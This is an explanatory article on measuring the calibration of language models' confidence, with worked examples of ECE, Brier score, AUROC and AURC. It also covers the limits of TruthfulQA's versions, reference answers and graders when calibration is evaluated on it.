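# Measuring language model calibration on TruthfulQA, and why deployed models communicate uncertainty badly

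## What calibration means and how it is calculated

Calibration is how closely the confidence attached to a set of predictions matches the share of them that turn out right. A weather service is well calibrated if it rains on about 80% of the days for which it gave an 80% chance of rain. Similarly, if a large language model is well calibrated on factual questions, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct.

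A language model can write a false answer as fluently as a true one, so the wording alone is a poor guide to whether a reader can rely on it. Abbasli, Toyoda and colleagues (2025) argue in *Comparing Uncertainty Measurement and Mitigation Methods for Large Language Models* that models must communicate their uncertainty if users are to know when to trust them. A model could do this by giving a confidence score with each answer, provided that the score matches how often answers with that score are correct.

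A model's stated confidence often doesn't match how often it is right. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) asked six models to answer questions and rate their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. One of the question sets was TruthfulQA, 817 questions in 38 categories that Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote to draw out imitative falsehoods, which are false answers to which a model assigns high probability because people often write them. For example, one question asks what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot, and the tempting wrong answer is arthritis. On the multiple-choice version, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 gave a confidence of 95 on 42% of the questions and was right on 81% of those. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 100 on 70% of the questions and was right on 75% of those. Newer models have since replaced both.

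The ratings in that experiment are confidence scores, a term for any number meant to show how likely an answer is to be correct. A model may report a score when asked, or a researcher may compute one from the probabilities the model gives to the words of its answer or from how often its repeated answers agree. Abbasli and colleagues note that some papers use "confidence" and "uncertainty" interchangeably, but they use "uncertainty" only for how much a model's confidence varies over many trials.

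Which version of a model a researcher tests also matters. A base model has learned only to predict text, so it may respond to a question by answering it or by writing more questions like it. Chat products use instruction-tuned models, which are base models given further training (post-training) to follow instructions and hold a conversation.

Some base models rarely give a usable answer when asked to state their confidence as a number. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) asked the base and tuned versions of five open models for an answer and a probability in a fixed format. The tuned versions gave usable replies to at least 89.8% of the questions in every set. Among the base versions, the usable share was 12% for Ministral-3-8B and 16% for Llama-3-8B, but 97% for Qwen3.5-9B. Even replies in the correct format may not be informative. In *Measurement Validity and Representation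 Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) offered the base version of Qwen2.5-7B five confidence labels. It almost always followed the format but used essentially two of the labels, "certain" and "no idea". Asking a base model for a confidence score is therefore unreliable, and comparisons between base and tuned models often have to use word probabilities instead.

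### Calibration and discrimination

Write $C$ for the confidence score of an answer. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define perfect calibration as

$$P(\text{correct} \mid C = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1.}$$

A model is calibrated if, among all its answers with a score of $p$, the share that is correct is $p$. Of 100 answers scored .8, 80 should be correct. This definition applies to groups of answers. Brom (2026) stresses in *Confidence Is Not a Promise* that calibration implies nothing about any single answer, so it doesn't identify which 20 of the 100 are wrong.

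Telling those 20 apart from the rest requires discrimination, which is how well a score ranks correct answers above wrong ones, whatever its scale. Suppose a forecaster in a town where it rains on 30% of days announces a 30% chance of rain every morning. The forecasts are calibrated, but they never help anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella. If the forecaster instead announced 99% before every wet day and 98% before every dry one, the forecasts would separate the two kinds of day perfectly despite being badly calibrated.

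A reader who has to act on an answer depends on both properties, and a small calculation makes clear how. Suppose that acting on a wrong answer costs $C_e$ and that checking an answer first costs $C_r$. If the score is calibrated, relying on an answer with confidence $c$ costs $(1-c)\,C_e$ on average, so relying is cheaper than checking whenever

$$c > 1 - \frac{C_r}{C_e}.$$

Brom proves that, for a calibrated score, no rule that uses confidence alone has a lower expected cost than checking an answer only when the expected cost of relying on it exceeds the cost of a check. If an error costs ten times as much as a check, the reader should rely on answers with confidence above .90 and check the others. Calibration justifies this threshold, but the number of answers above it, and so the amount of checking the reader avoids, depends on discrimination.

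### Ten answers and five ways to summarise them

Suppose a model answers ten questions and gets six right. Its confidence is 0.95, 0.95, 0.95, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8 on the correct answers, and 0.95, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8 on the wrong ones.

| Confidence | Correct | Wrong | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| .95 | 3 | 1 | .75 |
| .90 | 2 | 2 | .50 |
| .80 | 1 | 1 | .50 |
| All ten (mean .90) | 6 | 4 | .60 |

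The model is overconfident because its mean confidence is .90 but its accuracy is .60. The reader with the .90 threshold would rely on the four answers at .95, one of which is wrong. For this reader, that error is as bad as having to make ten checks, and checking all four answers would have taken only four.

A reliability diagram plots such a table. The researcher sorts the answers into intervals of confidence, called bins, and plots the accuracy in each bin against confidence. A calibrated score gives points on the diagonal, and points below the diagonal mean overconfidence. With ten bins of equal width, each including its lower edge, the two answers at .80 fall into one bin and the eight at .90 and .95 into another. The diagram then has one point at confidence .80 and accuracy .50 and another at confidence .925 and accuracy .625, both well below the diagonal. The diagram does not show how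 many answers each point represents, as Guo and colleagues point out, so a large gap may be based on only two answers.

Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number by averaging the gaps, with each bin weighted by its share of the answers. For $n$ answers in bins $B_1, \dots, B_M$,

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|,$$

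where $\text{acc}(B_m)$ is the share of correct answers in a bin and $\text{conf}(B_m)$ their mean confidence. Zero is the best value. In the example both gaps are .30, so

$$\text{ECE} = \tfrac{2}{10}\,|.50 - .80| + \tfrac{8}{10}\,|.625 - .925| = .30.$$

An ECE of .30 means that confidence and accuracy differ by 30 percentage points on average. This equals mean confidence minus accuracy (.90 − .60) because confidence is off in the same direction in every bin, so the gaps add up to the overall difference. Whenever that happens, ECE adds no information beyond those two averages.

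The Brier score needs no bins. Let $c_i$ be the confidence of answer $i$, and let $y_i$ be 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Then

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (c_i - y_i)^2.$$

A lower score is better here too. A correct answer at .95 adds only .0025 to the sum, while a wrong answer at .95 adds .9025. The six correct answers add .0675 in total and the four wrong ones add 3.1625. Dividing the sum by ten gives a Brier score of .323, nearly all of it from confident errors. Reporting .5 for every answer would give .25 on any set of questions.

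AUROC measures discrimination. The abbreviation stands for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the share of correct answers above a confidence threshold against the share of wrong answers above it as the threshold moves. The area has a simpler meaning: it is the chance that a random correct answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one, with ties counted as half. With $n_+$ correct and $n_-$ wrong answers,

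$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{n_+\,n_-}\sum_{i\,\text{correct}}\;\sum_{j\,\text{wrong}} \Bigl( \mathbf{1}[c_i > c_j] + \tfrac12\,\mathbf{1}[c_i = c_j] \Bigr),$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. A value of 1 means perfect ranking and .5 means ranking no better than chance.

Pairing each of the six correct answers with each of the four wrong ones gives 24 pairs. The correct answer has the higher score in 11 pairs, the wrong answer has the higher score in 5, and the scores tie in 8. Each tie counts as half, so AUROC is (11 + 4)/24 = .625. A third of the pairs are ties, which is one of several things that can make an AUROC figure misleading.

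AURC, the area under the risk-coverage curve, suits a system that answers when confidence is high and abstains otherwise. Order the answers from most to least confident, keep the first $k$, and compute the error rate among them. AURC is the average of those error rates as $k$ runs from 1 to $n$:

$$\text{AURC} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \frac{\text{errors among the } k \text{ most confident answers}}{k}.$$

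*Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) uses this form, which assumes that no two answers tie. Kim and Kang handle ties by ordering the tied answers at random and taking the expected value. Under their rule, the error rate in the example is .25 as long as the system keeps only answers at .95. It rises to .30 at five answers, .375 at eight, and .40 when the system answers everything. The average is .315.

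A lower AURC is better, but its scale depends on accuracy. With four wrong answers in ten, a random order gives .40 and a perfect order gives .113, so a model that makes fewer mistakes has a lower AURC even if its confidence is uninformative. One correction subtracts the value for a perfect order, which leaves .203 here. According to *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024), the corrected version still does not isolate ranking quality as intended.

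### Why ECE and AUROC cannot stand in for each other

The next table shows the same ten answers, with the same ones correct, but with different confidence scores.

| Confidence given to the ten answers | ECE (ten bins) | Brier | AUROC | AURC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As reported | .30 | .323 | .625 | .315 |
| .60 for every answer | 0 | .240 | .500 | .400 |
| Every score halved | .15 | .258 | .625 | .315 |
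| .30 subtracted from every score | 0 | .233 | .625 | .315 |

Giving every answer a confidence of .60, the overall accuracy, reduces ECE to 0. It also makes all 24 pairs ties, so AUROC drops to .5 and the score no longer helps find the four errors. Both *CALIBER* (2026) and *Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) warn about this case, so they report the two measures together.

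By contrast, halving every score changes ECE but leaves AUROC at .625 and AURC at .315, because the answers stay in the same order. ECE falls from .30 to .15 because mean confidence drops from .90 to .45, which is closer to the accuracy of .60, though now below it. Any change that preserves the order of the scores, including ties, leaves AUROC the same. Neither measure can replace the other, because scores with a good AUROC can be useless as probabilities, and scores with a good ECE can contain no information about individual answers.

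*How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (Del, Kängsepp and colleagues, 2026) relies only on AUROC, a ranking measure, because the confidence that models report is often on the wrong scale and because agreement among a handful of repeated answers can take only a few values. This is sensible if the aim is to find the signal that best sorts answers, since someone can correct the scale afterwards. But AUROC doesn't help a user who sees "95%" on a screen decide what to do. Kim and Kang recommend including a ranking measure alongside ECE in every report, which seems safer.

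The two also conflict in real models, so choosing a method by ECE alone can mean picking the one that is worse at spotting errors. Ghosh and colleagues compared stated confidence with agreement among ten sampled answers on 842 factual and mathematical questions, using small models of the Qwen2.5 family. Stated confidence had the better ECE, .033 against .068 with ten bins. Sampling agreement was much better at separating right answers from wrong ones, with about twice the resolution, the part of the Brier score that measures this separation. The explanation resembles the second row of the table. The models were right on 28% of the questions, and after recalibration their stated confidence clustered near that figure. In nine of the ten combinations of model and question set, it never rose above .50.

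### What the choice of bins does to ECE

Unlike the other measures, ECE has the further weakness that its value depends on how the researcher draws the bins. In the last row of the table, subtracting .30 turns the three scores into .65, .60 and .50. With ten bins, .65 and .60 fall into the same bin. The eight answers there have a mean confidence of .625 and an accuracy of .625, and ECE is 0. With twenty bins, the two scores fall into separate bins. The four answers at .65 are right 75% of the time and the four at .60 are right 50% of the time, so the first group is underconfident by .10 and the second is overconfident by .10. These errors canceled out in the wider bin, but now they are counted separately and ECE rises to .08.

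ECE also depends on which bin a score on a boundary is assigned to. Kim and Kang put it in the bin above, while Guo and colleagues put it in the bin below. Under the second convention, .60 and .65 fall in separate bins, and ECE is .08 with only ten bins. Scores on a boundary are common because models often report round numbers. In Dai and Wang's experiment, the three most frequent values made up between 78% and 92% of each model's reports on the usual 0 to 100 scale.

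Their results for real models show how much ECE can change with the choice of bins. For one fixed set of GPT-5.2's answers to MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge across 57 subjects, ECE was .082 with ten equal-width bins, .095 with fifteen and .102 with twenty. With ten bins that each held about the same number of answers, it was .051, half the highest figure. ECEs from different papers are therefore hard to compare unless both papers state their bins.

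No number of bins solves the problem. Too few can hide errors that cancel out, and *Non-Parametric Calibration for Classification* (2019) reports underestimates of this kind even with fifteen bins. Too many leave only a few answers in each bin, so chance variation can look like miscalibration. If a perfectly calibrated model has five answers in a bin, all at confidence .60, exactly three will be correct only about a third of the time. Because ECE uses the absolute gap, bins with more correct answers than expected do not offset bins with fewer, and the expected gap is about .17 even though the true gap is zero. With a hundred answers in the bin, it would be about .04. Experiments in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) confirm that the bias is worst for well-calibrated models and small samples. This is a problem for TruthfulQA, whose 817 questions leave about 80 per bin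 if the scores spread evenly across ten bins, and far fewer in most bins if they do not.

Some researchers replace bins with a smooth curve of accuracy against confidence, as in *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026). Smoothing removes the arbitrary bin edges, but a whole curve is still difficult to estimate from limited data. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) notes that no method can guarantee a good estimate of the squared-gap version of ECE from a finite sample without assumptions about the data.

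Comparisons within one study tend to hold when the binning changes. Dai and Wang found the same ordering of their confidence scales at every bin count they tried. When Kim and Kang replaced ten-bin ECE with three estimates that use no fixed bins, the difference between the two kinds of confidence they were comparing changed by .027 or less on average. A large difference between two ECEs from the same procedure is more reliable than the absolute value of an ECE.

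### Why the Brier score mixes calibration with discrimination

The Brier score avoids bins and has another advantage. It is a proper scoring rule, which means that honest probabilities give the best expected result. If an answer has a true chance $p$ of being correct and the model reports $c$, the expected penalty is

$$p\,(1-c)^2 + (1-p)\,c^2 = (c-p)^2 + p\,(1-p),$$

and this is smallest when $c = p$. ECE lacks the property, a criticism that *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) repeats. A model that knows one answer to be near certain and another to be a coin toss can report their average for both and still have an ECE of zero. The Brier score would be worse for it.

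The price is a number that is harder to interpret. Ghosh and colleagues use a decomposition from weather forecasting, due to Allan Murphy in 1973, that splits the Brier score into three parts. Put all answers with the same confidence into one group $g$, with $n_g$ answers, confidence $c_g$ and accuracy $a_g$, and let $a$ be the accuracy over all answers. Then

$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\sum_g \frac{n_g}{n}(c_g - a_g)^2}_{\text{reliability}} \;-\; \underbrace{\sum_g \frac{n_g}{n}(a_g - a)^2}_{\text{resolution}} \;+\; \underbrace{a\,(1-a)}_{\text{uncertainty}}.$$

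Reliability is calibration error, with the gaps squared. Resolution grows when the groups differ in accuracy, so it reflects how well the score sorts the answers, and it lowers the total. Uncertainty depends only on how many answers are correct. For the ten answers the formula gives

$$.098 - .015 + .24 = .323.$$

Most of what the model could improve is in the first term, reliability. If it kept its three groups but reported the true accuracy of each, reliability would be zero and the Brier score would be .225. That is only slightly better than the .240 it would get by giving every answer .60, because the resolution is only .015. Resolution is low because the groups at .90 and .80 are equally accurate, and only the group at .95 differs in accuracy.

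One part can also improve while another gets worse. In the table above, the constant .60 has a better Brier score than the original scores, even though it discards all the ranking information, because it loses only .015 in resolution and gains .098 in reliability. In the Qwen2.5 experiment, sampling agreement was less well calibrated than stated confidence, but its advantage in resolution more than made up for this, so it had the lower Brier score, .147 against .171. Always reporting the overall accuracy of 28% would have scored about .202 on those questions. The Brier score alone does not show whether a method did better because of its reliability or its resolution.

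The uncertainty term, and accuracy more generally, causes trouble when two models answer the same questions with different success. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) works through the simplest case, a model that gives every answer the same confidence $q$. Its Brier score at accuracy $a$ is

$$q^2 + a\,(1 - 2q).$$

A model that always reports a confidence of .9 gets a Brier score of .33 if it is right 60% of the time and .17 if it is right 80% of the time. Its ECE also falls, from .30 to .10. These improvements come entirely from higher accuracy. The confidence scores still don't indicate which answers are wrong, so AUROC is .5 in both cases. A researcher can avoid this problem by comparing two kinds of confidence score on one fixed set of answers. Accuracy is then the same for both, so any difference in Brier score must come from the confidence scores.

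## Choosing a version of TruthfulQA and grading the answers

All the measures in the previous section require each answer to be marked right or wrong. On TruthfulQA, that mark depends on which version of the benchmark a researcher uses and, if the model answers in its own words, on who or what grades the answers. Either choice can change the calibration result for the same model.

### The questions and the scores since 2021

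Lin and colleagues wrote the 817 questions in two rounds. They first wrote questions that some people would answer falsely because of a misconception, and tested each one several times on the largest version of GPT-3. They threw out the questions that GPT-3 consistently got right and kept 437. They then used that experience to write another 380 questions that they expected people and models to get wrong, but did not test these on GPT-3.

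Lin and colleagues targeted imitative falsehoods because other question sets rarely covered them and because a model that imitates human text more closely should produce more of them. Making models larger would therefore not be enough to solve the problem. But selecting questions that one model gets wrong could also favor odd wordings that happen to confuse it. To check for this, they turned the questions into ordinary trivia by changing one to three words in each. For example, GPT-3 wrongly said that fortune cookies come from China, but correctly said that chocolate chip cookies come from the United States. Larger models did better on the altered questions and worse on the originals, and paraphrasing the originals changed scores little. Most of the errors therefore seem to come from misconceptions, though the test cannot rule out subtler weaknesses.

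The original scores, from 2021, are out of date. The best model then, GPT-3 with a prompt that told it to avoid common myths, was truthful on 58% of the questions, while a person with internet access was truthful on 94%. Larger models generally did worse. In the GPT-Neo/J family of open models, the share of truthful answers fell from 44% with 125 million parameters to 27% with 6 billion.

That trend has since reversed. *Truth Knows No Language* (Calvo Figueras, Sagarzazu and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 open models from the Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 families. On the English questions, a judge model rated the tuned version of Gemma 2 27B truthful 84% of the time. The tuned Llama 3 scored 76% with 70 billion parameters and 66% with 8 billion. Larger base models also did better, though by only one point for Llama 3.

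*TruthfulQA-MC*, a record by the Stanford lab AIMS of 150 models' results on each question of one multiple-choice version, lists the benchmark as not saturated. Those models come from a 2023–2024 leaderboard, so the benchmark may be saturated for current models. Rising accuracy also makes confidence harder to evaluate, because a model that gets 95% of the 817 questions right gets only about 41 wrong, and its AUROC depends on where those 41 rank by confidence.

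### Four versions and what confidence means in each

In the main version, free generation, the model writes a sentence and a grader decides whether it is true. Confidence here means the chance that the model's own claim is correct. This version is the closest of the four to what a chat product does, and the only one that needs a grader.

The first multiple-choice version, MC1, offers one correct answer and usually four or five false ones. The original code computes the probability of each option separately and takes the most probable one as the model's choice. Many researchers now show the model all the options and ask it to pick one. Confidence here means the chance that the chosen option is correct, given that exactly one option is. A researcher can compute it by dividing the probability of the chosen option by the total for all options. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026)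 compares several confidence signals on multiple-choice TruthfulQA, including an option's average log-likelihood and the model's own true-or-false check.

A model's confidence in a multiple-choice answer can be much higher than its confidence in a free-form answer, because a model that could not have produced the correct answer may still rule out most of the options. Both scores can be well calibrated, since they estimate the probabilities of different events.

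The second score, MC2, uses all the true reference answers $T$ and all the false ones $F$ for a question. If $p(a)$ is the probability that the model gives to reference answer $a$, then

$$\text{MC2} = \frac{\sum_{a \in T} p(a)}{\sum_{a \in T} p(a) + \sum_{a \in F} p(a)}.$$

Suppose the true answers have a total probability of .03 and the false ones .07. MC2 is then .30. Adding a paraphrase of a false answer with probability .02 would lower MC2 to .25, although the model has not changed. Calculating MC2 requires knowing which answers are true, so it isn't a confidence score, though it looks like one. It also doesn't select an answer that can be graded right or wrong, which ECE, the Brier score and AUROC all require.

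The benchmark's creators added a binary version in January 2025. It shows the model one correct answer and one false answer that expresses the misconception. The file has 790 pairs because 27 questions have no selected false answer (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026, *Judging by the Cover*). If a researcher divides the probability of the chosen answer by the total for the pair, confidence cannot fall below .5, which means the model favors neither answer, and half of the bins in a ten-bin ECE stay empty. An ECE from this version is therefore not comparable with one from free generation, where a model can be 10% confident in its best guess.

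### Abstentions and hedged answers

Lin and colleagues call an answer truthful if it asserts nothing false, so a model that replied "I have no comment" to every question would score 100%. They therefore grade informativeness separately. The prompt that produced GPT-3's 58% truthfulness score included an instruction to reply "I have no comment" unless certain, and only 21% of the model's answers were both truthful and informative. Even the default prompt, which researchers still use, shows the model how to abstain by giving this reply as the answer to a nonsense question.

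Such replies can reverse a comparison. Calvo Figueras and colleagues found that the base version of Llama 3 70B was truthful on 59% of the questions in Spanish and 44% in English, but informative on 75% in Spanish and 96% in English. The model looked better in Spanish only because it declined to answer more often.

The problem is worse for calibration, because an abstention makes no claim that a confidence score could apply to. Suppose a model abstains on 20 of 100 questions and reports a confidence of 0 each time. It answers the other 80 with a confidence of .80 and gets 56 of them (70%) right.

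| Treatment of the 20 abstentions | Calculation | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, because truthful | .8 × .10 + .2 × 1.00 | .28 |
| Wrong, because they contain no answer | .8 × .10 + .2 × 0 | .08 |
| Left out | .10 | .10 |

The first row uses the standard truthfulness label, which makes the model appear badly underconfident on the questions where it abstained. Excluding abstentions is the clearest option, as long as the researcher reports how many there were. Otherwise a model could improve its ECE by declining every difficult question.

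Hedged answers still contain a claim, and their scores under the 2021 grading scheme depend mostly on whether that claim is true. "I'm not sure" followed by the myth that people use 10% of their brains gets a truth score of .2. A hedged answer that is right gets .8. Lin and colleagues count scores of .5 or more as true, so the hedge doesn't change the final label. This rule is also good for calibration, because if the grader gave credit for hedging, the model's doubt would affect both the confidence score and the label used to test that score.

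Researchers should not carry over some of the scheme's other labels. Answers with no truth value, such as a bare "No" to a question about why veins appear blue, get .5 and so count as truthful. For some questions, such as who won an election that has not happened yet, declining to answer is correct. Those questions need a separate group, or abstaining on them will look like a failure.

### Shortcuts in the multiple-choice versions

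Lin and colleagues originally wrote several versions of each reference answer so that graders could recognise different wordings. In MC1, those paraphrases make the answer easier to guess. Only one option can be correct, so if two options mean the same thing, both must be false. For example, the options for a question about the meaning of the song "Puff the Magic Dragon" include both smoking weed and smoking marijuana, so a reader can rule out both without knowing the song. Another shortcut is to pick the option least like the others.

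On a sample of 256 MC1 questions, a decision tree that applies these two rules without using the question could in theory reach 79.6% accuracy, compared with 22.4% for random guessing, though the 79.6% is probably a slight overestimate. A working version that used Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to apply the rules reached 66.6%.

It is less clear whether models use these shortcuts in practice. The benchmark's creators found that nearly all models scored higher on the binary version than on the original multiple choice, and took this as a sign that the extra options were not helping them. That is weak evidence, because random guessing gets 50% of the binary questions right. The creators still recommend the binary version, in case future models learn the shortcuts.

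But the binary version has a shortcut of its own. Namjoo and colleagues described each of its 1,580 answers by six features:

- whether it opens with a negation
- how many negations it contains
- how much it hedges
- how many words it has
- how long its words are on average
- how varied its vocabulary is

They then trained a logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, to separate true answers from false ones using only these features. On pairs it had not seen in training, it was right 68.9% of the time, with an AUC of .715. (AUC is the same quantity as AUROC, but here it measures how well the features separate true reference answers from false ones, and no model's confidence is involved.)

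Most of the classifier's performance comes from negation. About 25% of the true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of the false ones, and the word "nothing" appears in 61 true answers and no false ones. Removing the two negation features lowers the AUC to .592, while removing hedging lowers it only to .707. Some of this reliance on negation is unavoidable, since "no" is often the right reply to a question based on a myth. More flexible classifiers can use more cues. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) fine-tuned a small language model on the answer options alone, and the model reached 83% on the binary version.

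This affects confidence as well as accuracy. If a model gives more probability to answers that begin with "No", its confidence will tend to be higher when it is right, and its AUROC will be above .5 even if it has no information about the subject.

A confidence method trained on TruthfulQA can also come to rely on an answer's wording and length. Namjoo and colleagues trained nine classifiers on the internal representations of language models to tell true answers from false ones. They tested the classifiers on 131 new questions about misconceptions, where the false answers had the negations, hedges and extra length that usually mark true ones. The classifier built on Llama-3.2-3B chose the true answer only 27% of the time, far worse than guessing. Training on a cleaned version of the data raised this to 45% and significantly improved five of the nine classifiers.

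### The cleaned subset of 476 pairs

That cleaned version is TruthfulQA-476. Namjoo and colleagues made it by repeatedly removing the pair that most strengthened the link between surface features and truth, refitting their classifier after each removal. They stopped when the classifier's AUC was no higher than .53, then put back any pair that did not raise the AUC above .53. This left 476 of the 790 pairs, on which the six features separate true from false answers with an AUC of .528 and an accuracy of .522, close to chance.

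Removing 40% of the pairs makes estimates less precise. If a model is right on 70% of the questions, the standard error of its accuracy rises from about 1.6 percentage points to 2.1, and each confidence bin has fewer answers. Some topics also lose more than others. The subset keeps only 1 of 10 pairs on politics, 3 of 16 on nutrition and 6 of 22 on superstitions, but all 11 on mistaken assumptions of location. A researcher studying health or nutrition myths may therefore lose the most relevant questions.

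Models rank in a similar but not identical order on the 476-pair subset. Across 14 open models, the rank correlation between accuracy on the subset and on all 790 pairs is .915. Random subsets of the same size have an average correlation of .961, and 8% of them fall below .915. Some change in order is reasonable if certain models relied on surface features more than others. The filtering removes only shortcuts that these six features can detect, so a classifier that uses the full text of the answers may still find others. Reporting results on both sets shows how much a conclusion depends on the excluded pairs.

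### Wrong and outdated reference answers

Every version of TruthfulQA is limited by the quality of its reference answers. Lin and colleagues asked one outside researcher to choose between a true and a false reference answer on 100 questions, and the researcher disagreed with Lin and colleagues on 7. A second person answered 250 questions without seeing the references, and Lin and colleagues marked 6% of those answers as false. They suspect that some of these disagreements were hasty mistakes, and estimate that people would dispute 2 to 6% of their judgments. They also reworded 43 questions to make them less ambiguous.

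If 5% of the labels are wrong, a model that is always right and always certain will appear to be right 95% of the time, with an ECE of .05. That gap is too small to explain the worst results in the previous section, such as Gemini 3.1 Pro's 75% accuracy at a confidence of 100. But it matters for a model with few errors, because many of those errors may be mistakes in the labels.

Reference answers can also become wrong over time. Calvo Figueras and colleagues rely on an earlier analysis that classed 529 of the 817 questions as dependent on time or place, such as one about what it is illegal to do to a flag in the United States. *When Benchmarks Age* (2025) notes that nobody has systematically updated TruthfulQA and similar benchmarks as facts change. If a law has changed since 2021, a model that confidently gives the new answer will be correct, but the benchmark will count it as overconfident.

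Dropping all 529 questions would leave 288 that are mostly too easy. Some of the models that Calvo Figueras and colleagues tested scored close to 90% on them. It seems better to check the questions on which capable models confidently disagree with the reference answer, correct or remove the outdated ones, and publish a list of the changes. The researcher should do this before comparing confidence methods and apply the same changes to every method.

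### Ways to grade free answers

Exact match is the simplest grader. It requires the answer to be identical to a reference, ignoring punctuation and capitalization. Kim and Kang found that five models had an accuracy of only .023 to .048 on TruthfulQA under this rule. This is probably because most reference answers are full sentences, while Kim and Kang's prompt asked for the shortest possible guess.

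Their default rule, containment, also accepts an answer that contains a reference or forms part of one. For the question about cracking your knuckles, one true reference is "Nothing in particular happens if you crack your knuckles a lot." Containment would correctly accept "Nothing", but it would also accept "your knuckles". It would reject "It's harmless" unless another reference contained those words.

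A stricter grading rule lowers accuracy, which makes an overconfident score look worse calibrated and an underconfident one look better calibrated. On their three other question sets, Kim and Kang found that switching from containment to exact match reduced average accuracy from .493 to .387. When token confidence was mostly too low and stated confidence too high, the switch shifted the difference between their ECEs by an average of .181 in favour of token confidence.

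Judge models can identify correct answers even when the wording differs. Lin and colleagues made one, GPT-judge, by fine-tuning a smaller GPT-3 on about 22,000 labelled answers. Its verdicts matched human verdicts on 90 to 96% of answers from the largest model in each family they tested. Agreement fell to 80% on the longer answers GPT-3 gave when prompted to write in the style of a blog post, where GPT-judge tended to reject correct answers that were qualified or indirect. Current chat models often give long, qualified answers, so the original judge is a poor choice for grading them.

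Newer judges do well on both short and long answers, though they still need checking. Calvo Figueras and colleagues compared their judges with human verdicts on 400 answers in each language, using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect. The best judge, a fine-tuned Gemma 2 9B, reached .74 in English. It agreed with people much more closely than MC2 did, and about as closely as people agreed with each other.

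The judge should also see the reference answer. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, a model that compared free-form answers with a reference matched human grading better than multiple-choice scores or a judge without the reference did. This is especially important on TruthfulQA, because a judge without the reference may have learned the same misconception as the model it is grading.

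Human grading is slow and expensive, but it is still the standard researchers use to check other grading methods. Lin and colleagues hid the model's name from their graders, who gave each answer one of 13 descriptions, such as "mostly true" or "contradiction", which a fixed table converted into a score. About 80% of the answers closely matched a reference answer in meaning, so graders rarely had to look for new evidence.

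### How a shared length bias distorts AUROC

Every practical grader makes mistakes. Whether those mistakes matter for a comparison of confidence scores depends on which answers they affect.

Suppose first that the grader reverses each label at random with probability $p$, regardless of the answer. Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, derive the effect on AUROC, which for equal numbers of right and wrong answers is

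$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{noisy}} = (1-2p)\,\text{AUROC} + p.$$

When there are equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers, reversing 10% of the labels lowers an AUROC of .80 to .74 and one of .70 to .66. Both move toward .5, but the higher one remains higher. When the numbers are unequal, AUROCs move closer to .5, but the distance from .5 still shrinks by the same proportion for every score.

Mistakes that depend on the length of the answer are more harmful. They distort AUROC in three steps:

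1. The confidence score falls with length. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, and since each is below 1, every extra token lowers the product.
2. The grader also penalises length. ROUGE-L, for instance, measures the overlap in wording between an answer and the reference. In its usual form, extra words lower the result, so a correct answer with an explanation may fall below the threshold and count as wrong.
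3. The same long answers now have low confidence and the label "wrong". AUROC rewards the score for this, even though some of those answers are correct.

The effect can be large. In a simple example, a model gives eight answers, and the grader wrongly rejects the two that are long and correct. One confidence score depends only on answer length, while the other perfectly separates correct answers from incorrect ones.

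| Answers | Truth | Grader's label | Length-only score | Perfect score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 short | Correct | Correct | .9 | .8 |
| 2 short | Wrong | Wrong | .9 | .3 |
| 2 long | Correct | Wrong | .4 | .8 |
| 2 long | Wrong | Wrong | .4 | .3 |
| AUROC with true labels | | | .50 | 1.00 |
| AUROC with grader's labels | | | .83 | .83 |

The grader rates the useless score and the perfect one as equally good. Collecting more answers of the same kind would not help, because the error is systematic.

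Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, proved that any bias a grader shares with a confidence score skews AUROC in this way. They then tested for this effect across seven graders, eight confidence methods, four models and four question sets. Changing only the grader changed the ranking of the methods. Using the length of the answer as the confidence score was competitive with real methods when the grader measured shared words or similarity of meaning, but came last when the grader was a judge model.

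Four people labelled each of 450 answers to test which graders were reliable. The judge models' grades matched the human labels most closely and depended least on answer length. The word-overlap graders were also very sensitive to the threshold that separates right from wrong, and the best threshold differed between question sets. One variant of ROUGE-L that ignores extra words avoided the length bias, but it matched the human labels less closely. It can also accept a reply that lists several wrong answers along with the right one.

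Ielanskyi and colleagues measured how much a researcher could gain by choosing a convenient grader. They counted how often each method ranked in the top three, first with an average over several judge models and then with whichever grader suited the method best. Answer length went from ranking in the top three 31% of the time to 56%, and perplexity, a standard measure based on token probabilities, went from 12.5% to 44%. Length did fairly well even under the judges, which suggests that long answers really are wrong more often in some question sets. A link between confidence and length therefore doesn't prove bias, and only a check against human labels can show whether there is any.

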